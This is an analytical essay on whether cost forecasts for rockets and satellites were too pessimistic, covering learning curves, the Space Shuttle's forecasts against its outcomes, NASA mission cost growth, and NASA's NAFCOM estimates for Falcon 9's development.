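# Cost forecasts for rockets and satellites: were they too pessimistic, and what do the learning curves show?

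## Costs, prices and learning curves in spaceflight

The cost of reaching space has always limited what governments and companies do there. Many launches go to low Earth orbit, which extends up to about 2,000 km above the ground. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, compiled data on more than 4,400 launches and estimated that the average cost of sending a kilogram to low Earth orbit fell from about $87,000 in 1960 to $3,868 in 2025, both in 2024 dollars. Forecasters have been trying to predict this cost for more than fifty years.

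The forecasts' record matters now because large plans depend on launch costs falling further. Google researchers projected in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) that launch customers could plausibly pay $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* estimates that data centres in orbit could start to compete with those on the ground at a launch cost of around $100 per kilogram. The American rocket company SpaceX aimed for a stock-market valuation of $1.75 trillion in 2026. According to Scientific American's *SpaceX’s targeted $1.75-trillion valuation rests on engineering that hasn’t happened yet*, that figure depends on routine flights of the company's new rocket, Starship, and on orbital data centres.

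People who find such forecasts credible sometimes argue that experts also expected rockets and satellites to stay expensive, and were wrong. ISS Tracker's opinion piece *The internet was too expensive too* likens sceptics of orbital data centres to sceptics of the early internet. SpaceX told investors in May 2026 that its culture had let it "achieve what many deemed impossible".

If forecasters had on average predicted twice the actual cost, there would be some reason to halve their next forecast. This reasoning holds only if the record does show such a bias and the new forecast resembles the old ones. Even a long run of overestimates for rockets would not settle whether orbital data centres will be profitable. As Quartz (2026) pointed out, the disposable rockets that SpaceX competed against were not getting much cheaper, whereas data centres on the ground are.

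### What a launch consists of

An orbital rocket usually has two or more stages, each with its own engines and tanks. The first stage, or booster, lifts the vehicle off the pad, burns most of its propellant and separates. An upper stage then accelerates the payload (satellites, cargo or crew) to orbital speed. Besides the hardware, the launch company pays for a launch site, the people who prepare and test the vehicle, and flight control.

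A reusable rocket brings back some or all of its stages, whereas an expendable rocket discards them all on every flight. SpaceX's Falcon 9 lands its booster but needs a new upper stage for each flight, while the company designed Starship to return whole. Reuse also adds expenses. The booster has to hold back propellant for the landing, which cuts the payload, and technicians have to inspect and refurbish the hardware between flights. *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018) notes that reusable rockets also cost more to develop.

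Most of the savings from reusing a booster come in its first ten flights. If a booster costs B to build, flies n times and needs refurbishment costing r before each reflight, it adds roughly B/n + r to the cost of each flight. Flying it ten times instead of once cuts the construction cost per flight by 90%, and flying it a hundred times cuts it by 99%. After that, most of the remaining cost is refurbishment, the upper stage, the ground crew and the company's overheads.

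### Why one rocket has several costs

Cost analysts separate one-time spending from recurring spending. *Recurring, Nonrecurring, Fixed, and Variable Costs*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, classes design and qualification testing as one-time, and building and refurbishing operational units as recurring. A rocket's development cost is the one-time spending to design and test it before regular service. Marginal cost is the extra spending for one more flight. Average cost per flight is all spending over a period, including fixed costs, divided by the number of flights in that period.

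Suppose a launch company spends $1 billion a year on staff and facilities whether or not it flies, plus $50 million for each launch. Its average cost per flight is $300 million at four launches a year and $75 million at forty. The rocket and its marginal cost of $50 million are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the flight rate, meaning the number of launches a vehicle makes in a year. Estimates for real vehicles can vary almost as widely. Jones reported figures of $500 million, $750 million and $1.5 billion for a single flight of NASA's Space Shuttle.

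Statistical studies often use a narrower measure, unit flyaway cost, which covers making and preparing one vehicle, including overheads but not development. Terzi and Nicoli use it, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, defines launch costs in nearly the same words in the widely used dataset behind Our World in Data's *Cost of space launches to low Earth orbit* (2025). The measure suits expendable rockets. For reusable ones, analysts have to decide how many flights to spread the vehicle's cost over, and that decision can change the result by a factor of a hundred.

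According to The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship*, one Starship vehicle costs about $90 million to build, and the company's cost target assumes that it flies 100 times. Construction then costs $0.9 million per flight. Development, at $15 billion, adds $150 million per flight if the whole fleet makes 100 flights and $15 million if it makes 1,000. None of these figures includes propellant, refurbishment or staff. Forecasts of about $1 million and about $16 million per flight could both be right if the first counts only construction and the second adds development spread over 1,000 flights.

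Launch price is what the customer pays, and launch cost is what the company spends to carry out the launch. The website New Space Economy notes that Falcon 9's internal cost can fall without the customer price falling at the same rate. A company with few competitors has good reason to keep its prices up, as Terzi and Nicoli observe. Prices can also stay below cost for as long as someone funds the losses. SpaceX's launch business took in roughly $4.1 billion in 2025 and lost money, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX’s Money-Losing Rockets Are Biggest Asset in AI Dream* (2026). That business segment includes Starship, which was still in development, so the loss does not mean that Falcon 9 flights sell below cost.

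Most SpaceX flights have no price paid by an outside customer. The newsletter chartingtherubicon used the company's filing to count 165 Falcon launches in 2025, and 122 of them were internal missions, mostly for SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites.

### Cost per kilogram

To compare rockets of different sizes, analysts conventionally divide the cost of a launch by the largest payload mass the rocket can carry to low Earth orbit. Jones divided $62 million by 22,800 kg and got $2,720 per kilogram for Falcon 9, about a twentieth of the Shuttle's $54,500. Both figures are often quoted, but Brown (2026) points out in *Sending a kilogram to orbit cost roughly $55,000 in the Space Shuttle* that they are mismatched, because the $62 million is an advertised price and the Shuttle figure comes from the cost of a whole programme.

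The 22,800 kg payload figure is generous too, because it applies to a Falcon 9 that discards its booster, as Brown also notes. A flight that lands the booster can carry less. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines payload capacity as a theoretical figure from computer simulations and warns that actual missions may differ.

By chartingtherubicon's figures, the 43 Falcon launches for outside customers in 2025 carried 312 tonnes, or about 7.3 tonnes each. A $62 million launch with that load costs roughly $8,500 per kilogram, three times the headline price per kilogram. Unused capacity explains only part of the shortfall in load, because some payloads went to higher orbits, where the rocket can carry less, but the customer's price per kilogram is the same in either case.

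A customer that needs a whole rocket pays the full launch price, however light the satellite. Sharing a rocket lowers the price per kilogram, but not to the headline figure. SpaceX's shared flights start at $350,000 for 50 kg, with additional mass at $7,000 per kilogram, according to Brown. At that starting price, launching a single 10 kg satellite would cost $35,000 per kilogram. Delivering cargo to the International Space Station also costs more per kilogram, because Falcon 9 has to carry a Dragon capsule. Jones put that mission at $150 million for up to 6,000 kg, or $25,000 per kilogram, which reduces Falcon 9's cost advantage over the Shuttle to a factor of about four.

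Adjusting for inflation changes Jones's factor of 20 between Shuttle and Falcon 9 only modestly, to 23 in 2018 dollars. Over longer spans, the adjustment can determine whether a forecast looks too pessimistic or too optimistic. *Gas Core Reactors for Deep Space Propulsion* (2021) gives the cost of the Saturn V, the rocket of the Apollo Moon programme, as $110 million in 1970 dollars, or $680 million in 2015 dollars. Comparing an unadjusted 1970 forecast with a 2015 outcome would therefore make the forecast look about six times lower than it was.

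### Wright's law

Many forecasts of cheap launch rely on a regularity that Theodore Wright described in 1936 in a study of aeroplane costs. Each time cumulative production doubles, unit cost falls by a constant percentage. In symbols:

c = c₁ · x^(−b)

Here x is the total number of units produced, c₁ is the cost of the first unit, c is the cost once production has reached x, and b is a positive constant. Any doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall in cost per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

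At a 20% learning rate, a cost of $4,000 per kilogram falls to $3,200 after one doubling of cumulative production, $2,560 after two and about $2,050 after three, when cumulative production is eight times its starting level.

Cost forecasts based on learning curves are very sensitive to the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production. At 20%, a tenfold fall in cost takes a little over ten doublings, or about 1,300 times the original cumulative production. At 30%, it takes about six and a half doublings, or 90 times. Forecasters do not always have a measured rate to use. *Economics of In-Space Industry and Competitiveness of Lunar-Derived Rocket Propellant* (2023) gives 20% as a common value in industry but uses an assumed rate of 25% for manufacturing in space, partly on the grounds that a new industry has more room to learn, which may be right.

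The learning-curve formula also relates cost to cumulative production, not to time. A company that has made 100 launches and flies ten times a year needs ten years to double its total, another twenty to double it again and another forty for the third doubling. Cost keeps falling at a steady yearly pace only if production keeps growing, so forecasting cost for a particular year also requires forecasting demand.

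Researchers estimate b by taking logarithms, which turns the curve into a straight line with slope −b, and fitting that line to past data. Terzi and Nicoli count cumulative payload capacity launched instead of units built and get a slope of −0.34, or a learning rate of about 21%. The fit should use only recurring costs, a restriction GAO makes because the savings come from repetition and a company develops a given rocket only once.

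A learning curve tracks the cost of one product or product family as its maker gains experience, while an experience curve tracks average cost across a whole industry, including the effects of new designs and shifts to cheaper suppliers. Writers use the terms loosely. Analysts at CNA, an American research organisation, knowingly use "learning" even when the savings come from automation or better supply contracts.

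The two curves can move in different directions because the industry average depends on which rockets customers use. Suppose customers put 80% of their payload on a rocket that costs $10,000 per kilogram and 20% on one that costs $3,000. The average is $8,600. If the shares swap, the average drops to $4,400, although neither rocket has become cheaper. Terzi and Nicoli find that something similar happened before 1995, when costs within rocket families rose while the industry average fell. So a steep experience curve is weak evidence that one company can get the same reduction by flying one rocket more often. Experience may also reduce failures. In *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*, Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026) model the American launch industry and assume that past launches can improve reliability as well as lower costs.

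### Scoring a forecast

The score for a cost forecast is the forecast divided by the outcome, so a score above 1 means the forecast was pessimistic. If the outcome is $3,000 per kilogram, a forecast of $6,000 scores 2 and an optimistic forecast of $1,500 scores 0.5. Both are off by a factor of two, so their average score should be 1. The geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1, but the ordinary mean is 1.25, which wrongly suggests pessimism. For forecasts of demand or revenue, a score above 1 means the forecast was optimistic.

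The ratio is meaningful only if both numbers measure the same quantity in the same year's dollars, and if the forecast came before the result. Any conditions attached to the forecast also need checking. The imaginary company above could promise $75 million per flight at forty flights a year, fly only four times, and report $300 million per flight. Its cost estimate for forty flights a year would be sound, but it would have overestimated how often it would fly.

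Where old forecasts are scarce, researchers can run a hindcast, in which they fit a model only to old data and use it to predict later years whose results are already known. Terzi and Nicoli fitted their curve to data up to 2015 and compared its projections with actual costs up to 2025. This is a fair test of the fitted numbers but a less fair test of the choice of model, because they made that choice when they could already see the later data.

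Selection bias is harder to deal with. Hardware that became surprisingly cheap is famous, and nearly every forecast of its cost was too high, because otherwise the low cost would not have been a surprise. Hardware that stayed expensive is mostly forgotten, along with the forecasts that it would become cheap, and cancelled projects have no final cost to compare with the forecast. Anyone who starts from the famous successes will therefore find mostly pessimistic forecasts, even if the errors in the full set balance. The precedents in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* have this weakness. Solar panels did sustain a learning rate of about 20% for over forty years, which shows that such a run is possible but not how often one happens.

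Many forecasts of spaceflight costs were too optimistic. According to *Gas Core Reactors for Deep Space Propulsion*, most experts in the early 1970s expected launch to cost $2,200 per kilogram within a few years and $400 to $600 by the 1980s. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) compares the same forecasts with an average of $18,500 that lasted until about 2010. Dividing each forecast by that average gives scores of roughly 0.12 for the first and 0.02 to 0.03 for the second.

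This comparison is rough because the two papers label the same forecast figures with different years' dollars, and the average includes some small, expensive rockets. Still, it is hard to dispute that the forecasts were too low. The cheapest rocket in Jones's list that first flew between 1970 and 2000 was the Soviet Zenit 2, at $4,400 per kilogram, and the $2,200 forecast was only half of that.

In a more recent case, Jones cites a 2016 report that SpaceX chief executive Elon Musk believed full reuse could bring the cost of spaceflight down to $10 per pound, about $22 per kilogram, by 2025. In June 2026, SpaceX still expected Starship, the rocket meant to achieve full reuse, to deliver its first payload to orbit later that year.

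## Government programmes: estimates compared with final costs

The best-documented forecast of cheap reusable launch is the one for the Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011. NASA won approval for the Shuttle in January 1972, partly by arguing that a reusable vehicle would save money. The forecasts, the criticism they met at the time and the eventual spending are all on record, so readers can see which assumptions failed and by how much.

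### The economic case for the Shuttle

In the late 1960s it cost roughly $1,000 to put a pound of payload into low orbit, or about $2,200 per kilogram. Theurer, who had worked on the plans as an Air Force officer, recalled in *Space Shuttle* (1976) that NASA's managers thought existing technology could cut this to $100 per pound. In 1969 George Mueller, who ran NASA's human spaceflight office, gave a goal of $20 to $50 per pound, according to T. A. Heppenheimer's NASA history *The Space Shuttle Decision* (1999). Max Hunter of the aerospace company Lockheed suggested in 1970 that a reusable vehicle making 95 flights a year could cost $350,000 per flight.

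The White House budget office wanted evidence that the savings would repay the development cost, and it applied a discount rate of 10% a year. At that rate, a dollar saved ten years from now counts as 39 cents today. This test was hard to pass for a vehicle that would cost billions in the 1970s and save money only in the 1980s.

In August 1969 the budget office compared the projected costs of the Shuttle and the Titan III, an expendable rocket, over the years to 1985. At 28 flights a year the Shuttle would save $0.5 billion before discounting. At 55 flights a year it would save $6 billion before discounting, but make a small loss after discounting at 10%. NASA's best chance of showing that the Shuttle would save money was to forecast many flights.

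NASA first wanted a fully reusable vehicle with two winged, piloted stages. Its planners expected to spend $12.8 billion on development, the fleet and launch sites, after which each extra flight would cost $4.6 million. The budget office would not accept spending much more than $1 billion in any year, so NASA moved to a cheaper design with a reusable orbiter, a propellant tank discarded on every flight, and booster rockets. The change saved money in the 1970s but made later flights more expensive. According to Theurer, the goal of $100 per pound rose to about $160.

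NASA commissioned its main economic study of the Shuttle from Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton. *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System* (Heiss and Morgenstern, January 1972) compared several ways of carrying out the same American space programme, which would need 514 Shuttle flights between 1979 and 1990, or about 43 a year. It estimated that the whole programme would cost $42.0 billion in 1970 dollars with existing expendable rockets, $39.7 billion with new expendable rockets, and $34.7 billion with the Shuttle. At a 10% discount rate, the Shuttle would break even at about 30 flights a year.

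All of the projected $7.3 billion saving over existing rockets came from the satellites. With the Shuttle, engineers would be able to build them heavier and simpler from standard parts, and astronauts would bring them back for repair and reuse. In the study's tables, the costs of developing and flying the launch vehicles add up to about $12.2 billion with either the Shuttle or existing rockets, because the savings from the Shuttle's cheaper flights would only just cover its development.

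William Niskanen, an economist at the budget office, doubted that satellite makers would give up the compact, reliable designs they had developed. Joseph McGolrick, a NASA manager, later recalled that the satellite users NASA contacted had no interest in getting old satellites back.

NASA published its own estimates in March 1972, now assuming 581 flights. It put the cost to 1990 at $43.1 billion with the Shuttle and $48.3 billion with existing rockets, a saving of $5.2 billion in 1971 dollars. It also announced a launch cost of $160 per pound, which implies $10.4 million for a flight with a full load of 65,000 pounds.

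### GAO's review in 1973

Senator Walter Mondale asked GAO (then the General Accounting Office) to check the estimates. GAO's *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973) noted that the $160 figure assumed a full cargo bay on every flight and left out the $8.1 billion needed to develop the Shuttle and build the fleet. In NASA's flight plan, the average payload filled about 12% of capacity.

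When GAO included development costs and used the planned loads, the Shuttle cost $3,500 per pound, compared with $3,100 for existing expendable rockets and $2,600 for the proposed new ones. The Shuttle would therefore be the most expensive of the three per pound even if NASA met all its own targets for spending and flights. NASA objected that this average did not belong in a cost-benefit analysis, although it had published the $160 figure itself.

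The claimed saving also depended on the number of flights. In April 1973, during GAO's review, NASA raised its forecast from 581 flights to 779, and the claimed saving grew from $5.2 billion to $16.0 billion. When GAO discounted the costs of the 581-flight plan at 10%, there was no saving by 1990, because the Shuttle would cost $14.4 billion and existing rockets $14.2 billion.

GAO thought several of NASA's operating assumptions looked optimistic. NASA expected to launch the Shuttle with fewer people than the smaller, uncrewed Titan IIIC required. It planned for five orbiters and assumed it would lose no more than one in the first 1,000 flights, but it lost two in 135 flights.

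GAO concluded that the estimates were too uncertain to be the main reason for choosing the Shuttle. NASA's administrator replied that any error in the agency's economic models was on the cautious side, and said that NASA had completed the Apollo Moon programme without an overrun. Whether Apollo had an overrun depends on which estimate is used as the starting point. *The Space Shuttle Decision* gives its cost as $12.0 billion in mid-1963 and $21.35 billion by the first landing in 1969. The cost of Gemini, the crewed programme before Apollo, rose from $529 million to $1.283 billion. Without adjustment for inflation, the earlier figure divided by the later one is 0.56 for Apollo and 0.41 for Gemini.

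### What the Shuttle cost

Roger Pielke, a science-policy researcher at the University of Colorado, added up spending on the Space Shuttle as the programme ended in 2011. The United States spent more than $192 billion in 2010 dollars on the Shuttle from 1971 to 2010 and flew it 131 times. In the same dollars, the average cost per flight was about $1.2 billion in the operating years from 1982 and about $1.5 billion over the whole programme.

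Pielke's table gives each year's spending in both current and 2010 dollars, so the old forecasts can be converted. NASA's forecast of $10.4 million per flight is about $46 million in 2010 dollars, and the average cost per flight in the operating years was about 26 times that. But NASA's forecast excluded development, the fleet and later upgrades. GAO's 1973 total for Shuttle launches up to 1990 included development and fleet costs, so it is a fairer basis for comparison.

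| Shuttle launches up to 1990 (2010 dollars) | Forecast, 1972 | Outcome | Forecast divided by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending, including development | $71 billion | $98 billion | 0.73 |
| Flights | 581 | 37 | 16 |
| Average cost per flight | $123 million | $2.7 billion | 0.05 |

The two totals do not cover quite the same things. The forecast included a reusable upper stage that NASA never built, and the spending included a replacement for the orbiter Challenger, lost in 1986. Even so, NASA spent about 38% more than it had forecast and got one-sixteenth as many flights as planned.

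NASA's development estimate for the Space Shuttle was not far off. It put development and the fleet at $8.1 billion, or about $36 billion in 2010 dollars, and according to Pielke's table the programme had spent $38 billion by the end of 1981, the year of the first flight. This comparison makes the estimate look somewhat more accurate than it was, because NASA had not yet finished the fleet. It is still consistent with Pielke's summary of the programme's early years as slightly over budget and severely short in capability.

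### Fixed costs and the flight rate

Before the Shuttle first flew, NASA's projected average cost per flight rose 73% in constant 1975 dollars, from $16.1 million in June 1976 to $27.9 million in September 1980 (GAO 1982). GAO's *Space Shuttle Flight Rates* put the 1976 projection at about $50 million, apparently after adjusting for inflation, based on up to 60 flights a year. In fiscal year 1991, the Shuttle flew eight times, at an average cost of about $358 million per flight.

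The average cost of a shuttle flight depended heavily on the flight rate, because most of NASA's costs were fixed. GAO's *Space Transportation* (1993) reported an average cost of $413.5 million per flight for 1993, excluding development and major upgrades, and a marginal cost of $44.4 million. Dropping one flight would have saved NASA about a tenth of the average cost, because it had to pay the rest to keep the ability to fly eight or nine times a year.

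If the average assumes eight flights, the fixed cost for the year is

8 × ($413.5 million − $44.4 million) ≈ $2.95 billion.

Spreading that sum over more flights and adding the marginal cost gives:

| Flights a year | Fixed cost per flight | Average cost per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $369 million | $413.5 million |
| 24 | $123 million | $167 million |
| 50 | $59 million | $103 million |

Starting from nine flights instead of eight gives averages of about $183 million at 24 flights and $111 million at 50.

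In 1972 NASA promised a cost of $10.4 million per flight, or about $32 million in 1993 dollars. The actual average was about 13 times that. At 50 flights a year, close to the rate NASA had planned, it would still have been about three times the promised cost. The low flight rate therefore accounts for roughly a factor of four, and the other factor of three comes from underestimating what it would take to run the system at all.

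The calculation probably overstates the effect of the flight rate. NASA's marginal cost covered only the materials and staff that the agency could temporarily add or drop. Flying 50 times a year would have required more orbiters and permanent launch crews, so the "fixed" cost would have risen too.

It was also hard to tell in advance how much of the cost was fixed. An estimate by the US Congressional Budget Office assumed 24 Shuttle flights in 1989 and split operating costs equally between fixed and variable. The Shuttle flew five times that year, and by 1993 NASA put the fixed share at about 90%.

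Low demand was one of two reasons for the shortage of flights. Niskanen complained in the early 1970s that NASA's flight forecasts "start at a number that strains credibility and go up from there". The forecasts drew on the 1960s programme, which had included many small reconnaissance satellites that the Air Force was about to replace with fewer, larger ones.

Shuttle flights were also expensive because of the work needed between them. Designers of the original, fully reusable version expected to prepare it for its next flight in as little as two weeks. The Shuttle's busiest year was 1985, when the whole fleet flew nine times. By the early 1990s NASA had cut its planned maximum to 10 flights a year, and GAO doubted that it could manage even that without faster ground processing. GAO's *Space Shuttle* later reported that NASA had planned up to 10 missions a year and never launched more than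 eight. The labour that made each flight expensive also limited the number of flights, so the low flight rate was not simply bad luck that spoiled a sound cost estimate.

Even a sceptical forecast made with years of flight data turned out too optimistic. In 1992 Pielke and Radford Byerly used eight years of the Shuttle's record to predict the next twenty. They forecast a cost of about $800 million per flight for 1991 to 2010, and the outcome was about $1 billion, a forecast-to-outcome ratio of 0.8. They overestimated both the number of flights a year (eight, against an actual 4.7) and annual spending ($6.2 billion, against $4.7 billion), so the two errors partly cancelled out. The result fell well inside their published range of uncertainty, and their forecast was far more accurate than those made in 1972.

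The Shuttle may still have been a good purchase. In *Human Spaceflight Value Study*, a review from NASA's engineering cost office, Prince and Carson (2012) acknowledged that it never delivered the expected flight rate or savings. They still judged it good value because it kept astronauts in space at a lower cost per person per day than any earlier NASA programme and made it possible to build the International Space Station. The 1972 cost comparison was based on different benefits.

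### Two later attempts at cheaper launch

In 1996 NASA chose Lockheed Martin to build the X-33, a half-scale test vehicle for a proposed single-stage reusable rocket, VentureStar, which was meant to cut launch costs from about $10,000 per pound to $1,000. A hydrogen tank failed in a ground test in 1999, and NASA ended the project in 2001 after spending more than $900 million, without the X-33 ever flying. Comparisons of forecasts with outcomes leave out cancelled projects such as VentureStar, although it is as clear a case of over-optimism as the Shuttle.

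In the 1990s, the US Air Force's Evolved Expendable Launch Vehicle programme set the more modest goal of making launches at least 25% cheaper than on the older Titan, Atlas and Delta rockets. It produced two reliable vehicles, the Atlas V and Delta IV. The plan relied on commercial customers to share the fixed costs, but the commercial launches that forecasters expected did not materialise, so the rockets, like the Shuttle, flew less often than planned. The government ended up paying most of the fixed costs itself, and the price of a launch rose.

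### Cost growth in science missions and satellites

The Shuttle is only one programme, and a famous failure at that, so it could be unrepresentative in the same way as the famous successes. Larger samples give a milder picture. In 2008 Congress ordered a review of cost growth in NASA's Earth and space science missions, meaning the rise from an early estimate to the final or latest cost. The National Research Council's *Controlling Cost Growth of NASA Earth and Space Science Missions* (2010) gathered the results of earlier studies:

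| Sample | Cost growth |
|---|---|
| 15 NASA missions | 23% (mean) |
| 40 NASA missions | 27% (mean) |
| 25 NASA missions | 68% (mean) |
| 10 NASA missions | 76% (mean) |
| 29 NASA programmes | 77% (median) |
| 142 defence programmes, few of them space launches | 32% (mean) |

Cost growth of 27% corresponds to a score of 0.79, and growth of 77% to 0.56. On average, these estimates were too optimistic, but in most of the samples they missed by much less than a factor of two. The Shuttle estimate, which was off by a factor of ten or more, was an exception.

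Much of the spread between the studies comes from how early a cost estimate they use as the baseline. The study of 40 missions began with the preliminary design phase and left out launch and operations. The study of 29 programmes, GAO's *NASA Program Costs*, used the estimates from when Congress first authorised each programme, when engineers knew much less about what they would have to build. A third of the programmes in that sample more than doubled in cost, and three-quarters grew by over 50%. Three studies of the Chandra X-ray telescope put its cost growth at 5%, minus 2% and 194%. The highest figure came from GAO, which measured it before NASA cut the mission back.

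The sample of 40 is the most informative because the National Research Council had data on each mission. Nineteen missions grew by less than 15%, eight by 15 to 30%, and thirteen by more than 30%. Eleven missions caused about 80% of the total growth in dollars. The combined cost of all 40 rose about 18%, by $1.3 billion on initial estimates of $7.3 billion. This is lower than the mean growth per mission of 27%, partly because one very large satellite, Aqua, finished far below its first estimate after NASA reduced its scope.

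Medians are lower than means in the longer record as well. Mean cost growth was 43% for NASA missions of the 1970s and 36% for those of the 1990s, while the median was 26% in both decades. Two studies of 1980s missions found higher medians, of 50% and 60%. Cost growth did not fall steadily, as it might have if NASA's estimators had learned to correct for the bias. Within the sample of 40, the total cost of the 15 missions launched in 2003 or later grew by 29%, and that of the 25 earlier ones by only 6%.

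Most of the cost growth appears late. In one of the studies, costs had risen by an average of 7% at the critical design review, when engineers are supposed to have settled the design, and by 28% at launch. An estimate can therefore look sound for years but prove too low once the team starts to assemble and test the hardware.

### Why the estimates were too low

One explanation for low estimates is that a programme with a high estimate may never win approval. The National Research Council noted that teams competing for a mission have a motive to argue that they can meet its scientific goals cheaply. It also cited a 2003 Defense Department task force on military and intelligence satellites, which found that the procurement system was strongly biased towards unrealistically low estimates. The task force recommended that programmes hold a reserve of 20 to 25%.

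The Shuttle fits this explanation well. McGolrick described how Robert Lindley, who led NASA's early economic studies, collected estimates of future savings from headquarters staff. When they objected that nobody could know the numbers yet, he charmed them into giving an estimate anyway.

The optimism had some basis, though. Engineers had tested one J-2, the engine that powered the upper stages of the Saturn V, through 103 starts and 6.5 hours of running without an overhaul. Crews had prepared the X-15, a reusable rocket plane, for its next flight in as little as six working days. These results made it reasonable to think that a reusable spacecraft was possible, but they gave much less indication of what it would cost to maintain one that had to reach orbit and survive re-entry.

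Changes to requirements and budgets are another common cause of cost growth. When the budget office capped NASA's annual spending, NASA switched to a partly expendable Shuttle, which raised the expected cost of a flight from $4.6 million to $10.4 million. But the figures NASA announced in March 1972 already included this increase, so it cannot explain why actual costs were so much higher than announced.

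The small number of units also matters. NASA designs most science satellites around new instruments and builds only one of each, so the team cannot apply what it has learned to a second copy. The National Research Council says that difficulties with instruments may be the largest source of cost growth within a project's control. This would help explain why a minority of missions account for most of the overruns. Low bidding and technical surprises both seem to contribute, since low bidding alone would probably spread the overruns more evenly, and technical surprises alone would probably produce more large savings to balance the large overruns. The Council warned, however, that it is hard to establish cause and effect from these studies.

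Defenders of cheap-hardware forecasts can fairly reply that this record is weak evidence about commercial products made in volume. A company that builds thousands of similar satellites can correct a mistake in the next batch and does not have to redesign the product whenever Congress changes a budget. Relying on government experience can also make estimates too high, as when a NASA cost model based on past programmes greatly overestimated the development cost of Falcon 9. There would be little justification for adding NASA's average cost growth of 27% or 77% to a commercial estimate.

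The reply is weaker against the Shuttle's main error. NASA overestimated how often a reusable vehicle would fly and underestimated the staff and facilities it would have to pay for however often it flew. Neither mistake came from building a one-off scientific instrument. Private launch companies also have fixed costs, and they also have to persuade someone, usually investors, that demand will be high. The forecasters who turned out to be right about the Shuttle were the sceptics at GAO and the budget office, mainly because they questioned the flight schedule.

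## Falcon 9: outside estimates of development and reuse compared with results

Falcon 9 is the strongest case for the view that cost estimates in spaceflight have been too pessimistic. SpaceX reported spending about $300 million to develop the rocket, while a NASA cost model gave estimates of $1.7 billion and $4 billion. A leading competitor doubted that reusing boosters would save much money, and SpaceX has since flown one booster 37 times.

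### How a parametric cost model works

A parametric cost model predicts a project's cost from a few of its features, such as mass, using data on past projects. Analysts collect the final costs of earlier rockets and spacecraft, split them into subsystems such as tanks, engines and electronics, and fit an equation to each. A typical equation is

C = k · a · M^b

Here C is the cost of the subsystem, M is its mass, and a and b are constants set by the fit. The factor k adjusts for features other than mass, such as how much of the design is new and how the developer manages the work. The exponent b is usually below 1, so a heavier subsystem costs more in total but less per kilogram. If b is 0.6, doubling the mass raises the cost by about half.

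These models are useful early in a project, when engineers know roughly how heavy a rocket will be but have not designed its parts. They are less reliable for a project that differs from the ones in their data. The database for the NASA/Air Force Cost Model, or NAFCOM, contained past government projects but no commercially developed rockets. Analysts could change the management inputs to describe a leaner organisation, but they had no commercial rocket to check the effect against.

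### NASA's estimates and SpaceX's reported cost

NASA analysts applied the NASA/Air Force Cost Model (NAFCOM) to Falcon 9 in late 2010, a few months after the rocket's first flight. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) gives initial estimates, in 2010 dollars, of $3.977 billion to develop the rocket in NASA's usual way and $1.695 billion with a more commercial approach. Each figure includes one flight vehicle. (A detailed table in the document lists the second total as $1.659 billion, so someone probably swapped two digits.)

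SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, wrote in a letter to SpaceNews in early 2011 that Falcon 9 had gone from a blank sheet to its first launch in four years and seven months, for just over $300 million. Zapata's *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program* quotes a NASA market assessment that added about $90 million for Falcon 1, SpaceX's earlier and smaller rocket, because some of that work carried over. The market assessment stated that NASA had verified these costs.

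The table compares these two costs with NASA's initial estimates and with two revised ones that followed.

| NAFCOM estimate for Falcon 9 | Total (2010 dollars) | Divided by $300 million | Divided by $390 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial, NASA approach | $3,977 million | 13.3 | 10.2 |
| Initial, commercial approach | $1,695 million | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Revised, cost-plus contract | $1,383 million | 4.6 | 3.5 |
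| Revised, fixed-price contract | $443 million | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The claim that NASA was wrong by a factor of ten or more comes from the largest estimate. That estimate was of what NASA would have spent to develop Falcon 9 itself, which it never did, so there is no actual cost to compare it with. The $1.695 billion estimate is closer to a prediction of SpaceX's cost, and it was four to six times too high. But SpaceX had already spent most of the money by then, so this estimate was not a forecast in the ordinary sense either.

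Joseph Hamaker, a cost analyst at SAIC, which had developed NAFCOM, did better when he tried to estimate what SpaceX had actually spent. In January 2011 he argued that Falcon 9 and the Dragon capsule had together cost well over $1 billion, and probably about $1.5 billion. Shotwell replied that the figure was about $600 million, including demonstration flights, and that Hamaker had wrongly assumed SpaceX had always employed more than 1,000 people, as it did then. Hamaker's estimate was 2.5 times Shotwell's figure.

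But Dragon was not finished at that point. By Zapata's figures, NASA and SpaceX had put about $850 million into Falcon 9 and Dragon by the end of 2011. $1.5 billion is about 1.8 times that total.

### What changed when NASA revised the inputs

After the first estimates, NASA staff visited SpaceX and corrected their inputs. Falcon 9 had more in common with Falcon 1 and used more off-the-shelf hardware than they had assumed. They had also put some mass in the wrong categories, for example counting structural weight as electronics. The revised estimates included two test vehicles instead of one.

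The new estimate was $1.383 billion under a cost-plus contract, in which the government reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee, and $443 million under a fixed-price contract, in which the contractor pays for any overrun.

The rocket's mass barely changed between the runs, from 45,600 pounds to 45,586, but the estimate for design, development and testing, excluding flight vehicles, fell from $3.584 billion in the first NASA-style run to $300 million in the fixed-price run. Almost all of that twelvefold difference came from judgements about management, contracts and existing hardware. Someone using NAFCOM to forecast a new company's costs would have had to make those judgements correctly in advance.

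The final estimate of $300 million matches SpaceX's reported cost almost exactly, but SpaceX had published its figure by then. The match shows that analysts could find settings that reproduced the known cost, which is much weaker evidence that they could have predicted it.

The two revised estimates differ by $939 million. About half of this, $483 million, is because the fixed-price estimate leaves out the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for problems. Most of the rest comes from assuming less government oversight, stable requirements and a smaller, more efficient team. NASA gave oversight the most weight.

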